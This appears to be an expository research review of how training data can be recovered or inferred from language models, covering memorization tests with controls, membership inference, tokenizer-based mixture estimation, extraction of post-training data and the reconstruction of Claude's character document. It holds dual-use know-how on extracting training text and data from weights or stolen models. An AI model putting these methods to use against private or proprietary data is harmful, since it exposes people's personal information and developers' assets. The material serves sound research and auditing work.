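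In November 2025, European courts disagreed on whether a model's weights store the works it was trained on. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German musicians' rights society's case over song lyrics, a Munich court found that the model's parameters did store the works, and that both storing the lyrics and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright. Shortly before, in Getty Images v. Stability AI, a photo agency's case against the maker of an image generator, a London court ruled that the weights do not store the works and are not infringing copies, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*.

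The two rulings applied different laws to different kinds of model, so both could be right on their own facts. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so models are more likely to memorize them. Most pictures in a large photo archive probably have far fewer copies. The Munich ruling may be overturned, since it was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

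## How can one tell that a recovered text was in the corpus?

A language model can output a real text because it memorized the text, because the text is easy to predict, or because the prompt revealed it. Only memorization shows that the text was in the corpus, and a thief who has only the weights can't search the corpus to check.

A model that can count will write the numbers from 1 to 100 correctly whether or not it has memorized a page that lists them, and it can repeat a passage in its prompt by copying it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 50-token passages from Wikipedia. It exactly repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages from entries written after that data ended. Someone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken this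 copying for memorization.

The same mistake is harder to spot when a program writes the prompts. In a method that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. If the string is shorter than the sentence, the sentence counts as memorized. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of this method on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. That prompt contained several words of the remark, including "worst", "possible" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues had loosened the original method's rule for success after finding that the published code often reported successes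 that failed in practice, so this wasn't quite a test of that method.

### Comparing with texts from outside the corpus

The researchers discovered both examples by running the same procedure on controls, which are texts that could not have been in the training data. A tester can find controls without having the corpus, since anything written after the model's training data ends will usually do. The controls should otherwise match the text in question as closely as possible in source, format and length.

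Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. Each text's score is the probability that the model would continue its beginning with the real ending. With $N$ controls $W_1, \ldots, W_N$, the p-value of a text $s$ is

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

where the count is the number of controls that score at least as high as $s$.

Suppose a tester has 99 controls. If none scores as high as the text, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, it is 5/100, or 0.05. A text from outside the corpus, chosen in the same way as the controls, would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would rank first only 1 percent of the time. A tester who claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will therefore be wrong about at most 1 percent of outside texts. This is called a conformal test, and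 it works for any distribution of scores.

With 99 controls, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. To limit false claims to 0.1 percent, the tester needs at least 999 controls. Someone who tests 10,000 texts from outside the corpus at the 1 percent level will wrongly flag about 100 of them. A high p-value doesn't show that a text was absent from the corpus, because the model may not have memorized it.

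The test is much more useful to an author checking whether a model trained on their text than to a thief checking whether a model's output is real. The thief's text came from the model, so it will tend to have a high score even if the model made it up. Later news articles or web pages are not fair controls, because nobody chose them for being likely output. If the output is a person's phone number, the thief could ask the model for the numbers of invented people. If the model is just as confident in those answers, it is probably making up the real person's number too. If it is less confident, that is only weak evidence that the real person's number is genuine.

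### Why short matches mislead

Cooper and colleagues ran their test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce either the next 10 or the next 50.

| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
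|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Rate for controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Score needed to limit false claims to 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that score, minus the false-claim rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

(The first two rows use the greedy test. The rate for controls includes the extra 1 from the formula for the p-value.)

For 10-token endings, the model reproduced controls at about 24 percent of the rate for training passages. So it would have produced about a quarter of the apparent extractions without having seen the passages, but the test doesn't show which ones. For 50-token endings, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain older text that had been in the training data.

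The last two rows use the probability the model gives each ending, not just whether its first choice was right. An ordinary sentence often has only one likely ending, so a 10-token ending needs a probability of 95 percent to suggest memorization. A much lower probability is enough for a 50-token ending, because almost no unseen ending of that length gets even one in 100,000. The longer endings therefore reveal more memorization, even though the model reproduces fewer of them.

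Cooper and colleagues criticize several studies for counting short matches without controls. In one of these studies, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model a detailed summary of a passage from a book, including names, events and distinctive phrases, then counted any run of five or more words that matched the book. They removed five-word runs that also occurred in the prompt, but the model could have combined the prompt's words in a new order.

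Morris and colleagues argue that a model that produces a text has not necessarily memorized it. When they trained small models on enough web text without duplicates, the models reproduced training passages hardly more often than passages held back from training. Cooper and colleagues reply that the held-back passages may include near copies of training text, which the model has in effect seen. Both groups agree that a reproduced passage means little without a comparison. Their results may differ mainly because Wikipedia articles have many copies on the web, while Morris and colleagues had removed exact copies from their data.

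Controls that contain training text make the test undercount memorization. When Cooper and colleagues removed 12 such controls out of 5,000, the measured rate of memorization at the strictest level rose from 0.44 to 3.06 percent. The test can also overcount memorization if the controls are harder to predict than the texts being tested. That could have happened here, because an entry from 2024 may well be about people and events missing from the model's training data. The stated limit on false claims of memorization holds only if the difference in dates doesn't affect the scores.

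### Memorized text that no one will ever see

Cooper and colleagues compared a book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author. They scored every stretch of 50 tokens in both, given the 50 tokens before it. They used the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the earlier one.

| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share of earlier book above threshold |
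|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | Almost none |

The researchers first had to remove quotations of older work from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model can reproduce well.

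Even a probability as low as the threshold of $10^{-21}$ can be evidence that a 50-token stretch was in the corpus. An ordinary stretch of that length has a probability of only about $10^{-41}$, so one at the threshold is some $10^{20}$ times more likely.

The comparison gives no false-claim rate, because overlapping stretches of one book are not independent random samples. The threshold also depends on a single control book, and another might have scored higher. But much of the result would hold at a higher threshold. When the researchers required scores at least 100,000 times each threshold, 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* still qualified.

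Most of this text will never appear in the model's output. If a passage has probability $p$ at each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a small probability $p$ of producing a passage on each attempt, a tester needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At $p = 10^{-21}$, that is $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With 100,000 attempts at each passage, a tester could expect to see only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 percent allowing up to five edits. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractable only if it passes the comparison with controls and the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

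With the weights, or a service that reports the probability of every token, an author who has a copy of the book can calculate how likely the model is to generate its text, even when that probability is tiny. A leak of weights could therefore let authors prove that a model had memorized their books, but a thief without copies could recover only a small part of the text.

### Membership inference on ordinary text

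The conformal test is a form of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version sets a cutoff for the loss and counts any text with a lower loss as part of the corpus. The model doesn't have to reproduce anything, and Morris and colleagues found that this method always did better than extraction. In some of their experiments, it identified training texts almost perfectly even though the model could not complete any of them.

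This test works much less well on the average text in a large corpus, because the model has stored so little about each one. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Olmo 3 has room for about 0.02 bits for each token it trained on. If it spread its memory evenly, a 64-token passage would take about 1.3 bits less to encode than if the model had never seen it. But the whole passage takes around 170 bits, and two passages can easily differ by dozens of bits because they are different kinds of text, such as a cookie notice and a poem.

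Morris and colleagues worked out how quickly membership inference gets harder as the corpus grows. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that really were in the training data with the share of training texts that the test flagged. In their setup, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They fitted the curve

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c_1\,\sigma\!\left(c_2\left(\frac{|D|}{\text{capacity}} + c_3\right)\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

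where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. Because $c_2$ is negative, the score starts near 1 for a tiny dataset and falls toward 0.5 as the dataset grows. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make the test perfect on an infinite corpus and contradict its own results.)

They then used the curve to choose dataset sizes for two larger models and checked the predictions:

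| Predicted F1 | Training sequences, 124 million parameters | Observed F1 | Training sequences, 1.56 billion parameters | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 million | 0.98 | 18.9 million | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 6.1 million | 0.66 | 76.8 million | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 13.6 million | 0.53 | 170.7 million | 0.55 |

The predictions were good at both ends and 4 to 9 points too high in the middle. If these sequences had 64 tokens, like those in the earlier experiments, the largest datasets contained only about seven tokens per parameter, and the test already did little better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the test fails completely on models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 has about 170, and the largest K2-Horizon model has about 40. Nobody checked the predictions at those ratios, but more data per parameter should make the test even weaker. The result applies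 to average texts, so it doesn't conflict with the clear signal from *The Da Vinci Code*, which the model memorized far better than average.

Stronger attacks account for some texts being easier to predict than others. One, called LiRA, trains many extra models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Cooper and colleagues describe a version with 256 such models. Training 256 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost over $3 billion, at the earlier estimate of $13 million per pre-training run. The attacker would also need a training corpus much like the original. Smaller copies would be cheaper, but the attack relies on the extra models coming from the same process as the target.

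Testing many texts together is an easier way to get a stronger signal. Suppose the encoded lengths of 64-token passages vary by about 50 bits around their average. A difference of 1.3 bits is then almost undetectable in one passage, but averaging 40,000 passages cuts the random error to about a quarter of a bit. A large publisher could supply that many. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference between the suspected texts and the texts they are compared with, however. If the comparison texts are newer and take two bits more to encode simply because they are about newer things, the older texts will look like training data even if they weren't in the corpus.

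### Did OpenAI train on O'Reilly's books?

This problem affects a well-known attempt to show that OpenAI trained on paywalled books. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. The company supplied the books, and its founder, Tim O'Reilly, co-wrote the paper.

The researchers split the books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words. For each paragraph, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases, and the model under test had to pick the original out of the four. The tested model answered each question 24 times, once for every possible order of the answers, so that a preference for the first or last answer couldn't affect the result.

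A high quiz score doesn't prove that a model has seen a book. GPT-4o picked the right paragraph 78 percent of the time even for books published after its training data ended, evidently because it could tell human writing from another model's paraphrase. Guessing would give 25 percent. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared quiz scores for books from before the cutoff with scores for books from after it. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen older book has a higher quiz score than a randomly chosen newer one. The AUROC should be about 50 percent if the model has seen neither group and the two groups are equally hard.

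| Model | Free previews | Paywalled text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 55% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 82% |

The 82 percent suggests that GPT-4o trained on paywalled text from many of the older books. The researchers note that all the books were in Library Genesis, the pirate library that Anthropic also used. They also acknowledge that some passages could have reached OpenAI through its users' questions.

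But every book GPT-4o might have been trained on is older than every book it can't have been trained on. Technical books change quickly, and a model may more easily recognize human writing about software covered in its training data. Rosenblat and colleagues answer that GPT-4o Mini, with the same cutoff date, scored only 56 percent, so the dates alone can't explain the result. This only partly answers the objection, because GPT-4o Mini is a weaker model and may fail to detect differences between old and new books that GPT-4o detects, just as it may fail to recall books it was trained on.

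The difference between previews and paywalled text is better evidence, because both come from the same books and share the same dates. If only the dates mattered, GPT-4o should have had similar scores on both. Yet if the model did train on the books, it is odd that it scored lower on the previews, since free text is easier to collect and more often copied. The researchers suggest that the previews, which include the opening of every chapter, are more formulaic and so harder to memorize. But formulaic text might also contain fewer signs of when it was written, in which case the dates could still explain the difference.

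The sample is also small. Only 18 percent of the paragraphs in GPT-4o's test came from books published after the cutoff, which would be about five books of average length. The researchers call the finding preliminary and say the uncertainty is high at the level of whole books. The finding is a good reason to ask OpenAI what it trained on, but it isn't proof.

A publisher could avoid the problem of dates in its future books by writing 100 versions of a paragraph, publishing one chosen at random, and keeping the other 99 secret. If a later model gave the published version the highest probability, the p-value would be 0.01. All the versions would have the same date, author and subject, and the random choice would guarantee a fair comparison. Repeating this with other paragraphs would strengthen the evidence.

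### Checking a corpus with the developer's help

The problem is much easier if the developer wants to prove what it trained on. It can give an auditor the corpus in training order, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the text that supposedly came next, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Each step depends on the text in its batch, so the wrong text should lead to different weights.

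This works only if the checkpoints include the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. Even then, the match may not be exact, because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, differences in hardware can change the result of training. The auditor therefore has to allow for small deviations, and could measure their usual size by running the same stretch of training twice.

A checker can repeat a random sample of the training run rather than all of it. Suppose the developer of a model like Olmo 3 saved 500 evenly spaced checkpoints. At the earlier estimate of $1.5 million for the full run, repeating the stretch between one checkpoint and the next would cost about $3,000. If the developer had lied about the text in 5 percent of the stretches, and repeating a stretch always exposed the lie, repeating 59 stretches chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least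 one lie and would cost roughly $180,000.

Another check takes even less compute because it requires no training. If the developer shuffled the corpus, the text used for training just before a checkpoint has the same mix of sources and dates as the text used just after it, so each is an almost ideal control for the other. The auditor can measure the checkpoint's loss on both, and it should be slightly lower on average for the earlier text. Someone who had bought a supposedly stolen corpus could do the same with leaked checkpoints if the files also recorded the training order.

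The loss check can confirm that the model saw the listed text, but it can't reveal text that the developer left off the list. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal omitted text if that text made up a large enough share of the stretch. A single pirated novel of 100,000 tokens would make up only 0.3 percent of one of K2-Horizon's batches, and its effect on the weights could be too small to distinguish from the effects of different hardware.

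## What can be learned about a corpus without recovering its text?

Outsiders can learn the proportions of a corpus much more easily than its sentences, because proportions take very few bits to describe. Describing how a corpus divides into five kinds of text, to the nearest percent, takes 23 bits. Describing the shares of 116 languages and kinds of text, to the nearest tenth of a percent, takes about 530 bits, roughly as many as a 200-token paragraph at 2.7 bits per token.

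The proportions of different kinds of text in a corpus also affect the whole model. A sentence that occurs once contributes to one training step out of hundreds of thousands, but if a tenth of the corpus is French, nearly every batch contains French. The model has to learn that share to predict well, because with no preceding text, it gets the lowest loss by starting in French as often as the training documents do. In principle, someone could have a pre-trained model write 10,000 documents without a prompt and count the French ones, which would estimate the share with a typical sampling error of 0.3 percentage points. Post-training would distort the count, since a chatbot trained on mostly English conversations would start in English more often.

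Researchers have tried several more practical methods, which need different kinds of access:

| Source of evidence | What an outsider needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The tokenizer and sample texts of each kind | Shares of languages, code and books |
| Change in weights during fine-tuning | Weights from before and after, and labeled examples from the same sources | Shares of each category in the fine-tuning data |
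| Unusual tokens | The vocabulary and the model's answers, ideally also its weights | Whether certain phrases were in the training text |
| Chat format | A model that the outsider can run directly | Near copies of post-training examples |

### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The tokenizer stores the merges in order because it has to apply them to new text in the same order. The list therefore records which pair was the most common in the sample at each step.

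Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this list to calculate the mixture of text behind a tokenizer. Suppose a developer trained a tokenizer on English and Spanish in unknown proportions. An outsider first counts pairs in samples of both languages. These counts, per 100,000 pairs, are invented:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 300 | 0 |
| d + e | 100 | 250 |
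| th + e, after the first merge | 200 | 0 |

If the tokenizer's first merge was t + h, that pair was at least as common in the mixture as d + e. With $\alpha$ as the share of English,

$$300\alpha \ge 100\alpha + 250(1-\alpha)$$

so English made up at least 56 percent. If the second merge was d + e, that pair was at least as common as th + e:

$$100\alpha + 250(1-\alpha) \ge 200\alpha$$

This puts English at no more than 71 percent. Two merges have already narrowed the range to between 56 and 71 percent, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands.

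With more categories, every merge $m$ gives one inequality for each pair $p$ that it beat:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$, and $c_{i,m}$ and $c_{i,p}$ are the counts of the two pairs in that category at that point. Some of the inequalities will conflict because the outsider's samples are not the developer's actual text. Hayase and colleagues therefore allowed violations and used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that minimized the total violation.

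They first tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. For mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five sources, such as books, Wikipedia and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because English text from different sources uses much the same words. They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated content of its training text |
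|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% languages other than English |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% languages other than English, 7.4% books |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 17.4% books, 3.7% languages other than English |

The GPT-2 figure fits OpenAI's statement that it filtered that model's training text to keep only English. None of these estimates required any weights. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can work out what a request will cost, although Anthropic kept the one for Claude 3 private. Someone who stole a model's weights would probably get the tokenizer too, because the model is of little use without it.

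The main weakness of the method is that a tokenizer's training text may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 percent of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1 percent for the tokenizer's training data and suspect that Meta used a different mix for it. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's text rather than Meta's.

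The estimates for commercial tokenizers are probably also less accurate than the controlled tests suggest. When Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on general web text, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. Estimates with that error can still distinguish a mostly English corpus from a multilingual one. Leaving out some of the languages also made the estimates worse, though they remained much better than guessing.

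### Estimating shares from the weights

*WARP* estimates the mixture of a fine-tuning set from the weights before and after fine-tuning. Like the search for substitute training text by Morris and colleagues, it creates artificial checkpoints between the two. At each checkpoint $\tilde\theta$, it takes labeled examples $x$ from the same sources as the fine-tuning data and calculates

$$m(x) = \frac{-\nabla \ell(x;\tilde\theta)\cdot(\theta_f-\tilde\theta)}{\lVert \theta_f-\tilde\theta\rVert}$$

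where $\theta_f$ stands for the fine-tuned weights. The score is high if training on the example would push the model toward them. If sports stories score higher on average than business stories, sports probably had a larger share of the data. A small neural network converts the average scores into shares, after training on models whose mixtures are known.

The researchers tested this on two small, older models, BERT and GPT-2 Small. For each of four datasets, they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The categories included news topics and review star ratings. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the estimated and true shares. An error of 0.01 is one percentage point.

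| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| *WARP* | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Some of the results behind these averages are weak. With each model, membership inference was more accurate than *WARP* on two of the four datasets. On Yahoo questions in ten categories, *WARP*'s error with GPT-2 Small was 0.064, hardly better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares.

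The method would be much harder to use on pre-training data, because the starting weights are random and usually secret, and the attacker would have to pre-train dozens of comparison models with known mixtures. A simpler version of *WARP* avoids the comparison models but is less accurate. The researchers have not tried either version on a modern model fine-tuned in several stages.

Another approach is to have a capable language model inspect the weights. Researchers at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the middle layers of three small networks that had learned to predict characters in Python code, English, or Japanese written in Latin letters. Kundu (2026) reports in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts. Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and newly trained networks.

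Kundu removed the layers that connect a network to its characters, which left 7.1 million parameters. Claude could do calculations on these weights but was not allowed to run the network. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so its five correct answers on the English network are no evidence that it could identify the language from the weights.

Claude did correctly find the main part of each network that copies repeated text. It also estimated that the Python network distinguished about 75 to 100 different characters and the other two only 26 to 38. Code uses more symbols than ordinary prose, so these estimates were a useful clue to the language, but Claude interpreted all of them as signs of English. This suggests that the weights contained relevant information that Claude misinterpreted.

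The two studies used different networks, and Astra had only two attempts at each, so they can't show which model is better at this. The test was also harder than a thief's task, because a complete set of stolen weights normally comes with a vocabulary, whose tokens make it easy to tell Python from Japanese.

### What unusual tokens reveal about gpt-oss

A developer fixes the vocabulary before training, so it can contain tokens that the model rarely or never sees. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, looked for such tokens in the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which have 20.9 billion and 116.8 billion parameters (OpenAI, *gpt-oss*). The models share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Finke notes that OpenAI described their training text only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general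 knowledge.

Finke calculated the length of each token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it in the embedding table. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 tokens had very short vectors, with lengths of around 2. Finke concluded that these tokens had never occurred in training and that weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, had shortened their vectors. If so, the remaining length could help to estimate how many steps OpenAI had trained for.

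Readers on Hacker News suggested a simpler explanation, that tokens the model never saw in training may have kept their small starting values. One reader added that developers usually exempt embeddings from weight decay. If so, Finke was right that the tokens were unused, but the number of training steps can't be inferred from the lengths of their vectors. Little can be learned about OpenAI's sources from the short vectors either, since nearly all of them belong to reserved tokens or to single bytes that rarely or never occur on their own in ordinary text.

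The tokens with long vectors include many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites. These phrases must have been common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, but that doesn't show the models trained on them. The length of the vectors doesn't show it either, because length depends on many things, as a reader of Finke's analysis pointed out.

Finke therefore tested whether the models understood the tokens. A model that never trained on a token would have a meaningless vector for it and should be unable to translate the phrase. Finke asked several versions of GPT-5 and gpt-oss about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors, four times each. The models recognized some and consistently failed on others. Claude 4, which Finke used as a control, got all of them right, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate.

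The phrases the models recognized were probably in their training text. The failures suggest that OpenAI filtered out much of the spam before training, or that it built the tokenizer from different text. Either way, the failures are further evidence that a tokenizer can give a misleading picture of the corpus.

Even a recognized phrase doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the site it came from. Some of the phrases also appear on GitHub, in spam and in lists of terms to block. The models tended to do better on phrases with more GitHub search results (a correlation of 0.448). Finke acknowledges that this doesn't prove GitHub was the source, because those phrases may be more common across the web.

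### Why post-training data is easier to recover

Going by the earlier capacity figures, post-training data can be small enough to fit in a model's weights. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, for example, could hold its whole fine-tuning set of 939,000 examples (about 1.3 billion tokens) 13 times over.

Developers often repeat post-training data, and it can contain many versions of the same task. It also comes near the end of training, so there is less later training to overwrite it. Its format is recognizable because developers put special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns in a conversation, and they typically introduce these markers only in post-training. A model that starts writing from such a marker therefore tends to produce something like a post-training example.

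Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used this tendency to generate a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared each with the published fine-tuning set. Almost none of the samples they checked were close enough in wording to count as copies, but many differed from a training example only in unimportant details.

One sample had the same arithmetic question, correct answer and explanation as a training example, but different wrong answer choices. Comparing their characters gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a near copy, while a program that compares meanings gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters undercounts the recoverable data by a factor of at least ten.

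That estimate depends on a hand-chosen threshold for similar meaning. A newly invented problem can also get a high score if it follows a familiar pattern. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to prove that a particular example was in the training set, but hardly at all to a competitor, who can train on the new problem just as well.

To find out how useful the samples were, Barbero and colleagues used about 930,000 of them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They compared the result with the same model fine-tuned on the original data:

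| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The extracted data worked about as well except on precise instructions, probably because too few of the samples covered them, the researchers think. They also used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the samples, so the results may not be due entirely to OLMo 2's weights.

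Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, also reproduced some of its training questions exactly. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and isn't designed to make a model predict the questions, and because Tan and colleagues found that it stored none of their random secrets.

Part of the explanation may be that Qwen 2.5, the model Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained from, had already seen some of the problems in pre-training. But the probability of some questions also rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during reinforcement learning, and Barbero and colleagues don't know why. In a separate test, they extracted 57,000 problems from a model they had trained themselves. Training on those problems worked about as well as training on the original ones.

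Some examples were much easier to recover than others. The easiest tended to resemble text from earlier stages of training or to exist in several versions. Unusual, expensive examples that a developer commissioned may therefore be the hardest to extract.

The method also requires control over the markers, which users of open models have and someone who had stolen a closed model's weights would have too. Otherwise, the company's servers add the markers to a closed model's input, and Barbero and colleagues did not test whether an outsider could get around this.

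### The document on Claude's character

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss reconstructed a document of about 14,000 tokens from the model's answers and posted it on the forum LessWrong. It described the character, values and priorities that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Weiss had sampled the text many times and kept the wording the samples had in common. This consistency suggested that Claude had memorized the text, but it couldn't prove that a real document existed, because a model can also make up the same text repeatedly.

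Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, soon confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that such extractions were not always completely accurate, but that most were fairly faithful to the original. In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised version of the document as Claude's constitution.

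A document of this length takes less than 5 kilobytes to store at 2.7 bits per token. As with novels, how much storing it lowers a model's loss depends on how often it is repeated. A single copy would make up about a billionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus, while 100 copies would make up about 0.1 percent of a fine-tuning set the size of OLMo 2's. Memorizing the document would therefore lower the loss about a million times as much during that fine-tuning as during training on the larger corpus.

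Competitors learned from the document what behavior Anthropic was aiming for, but it didn't include the examples and ratings Anthropic used to train that behavior.
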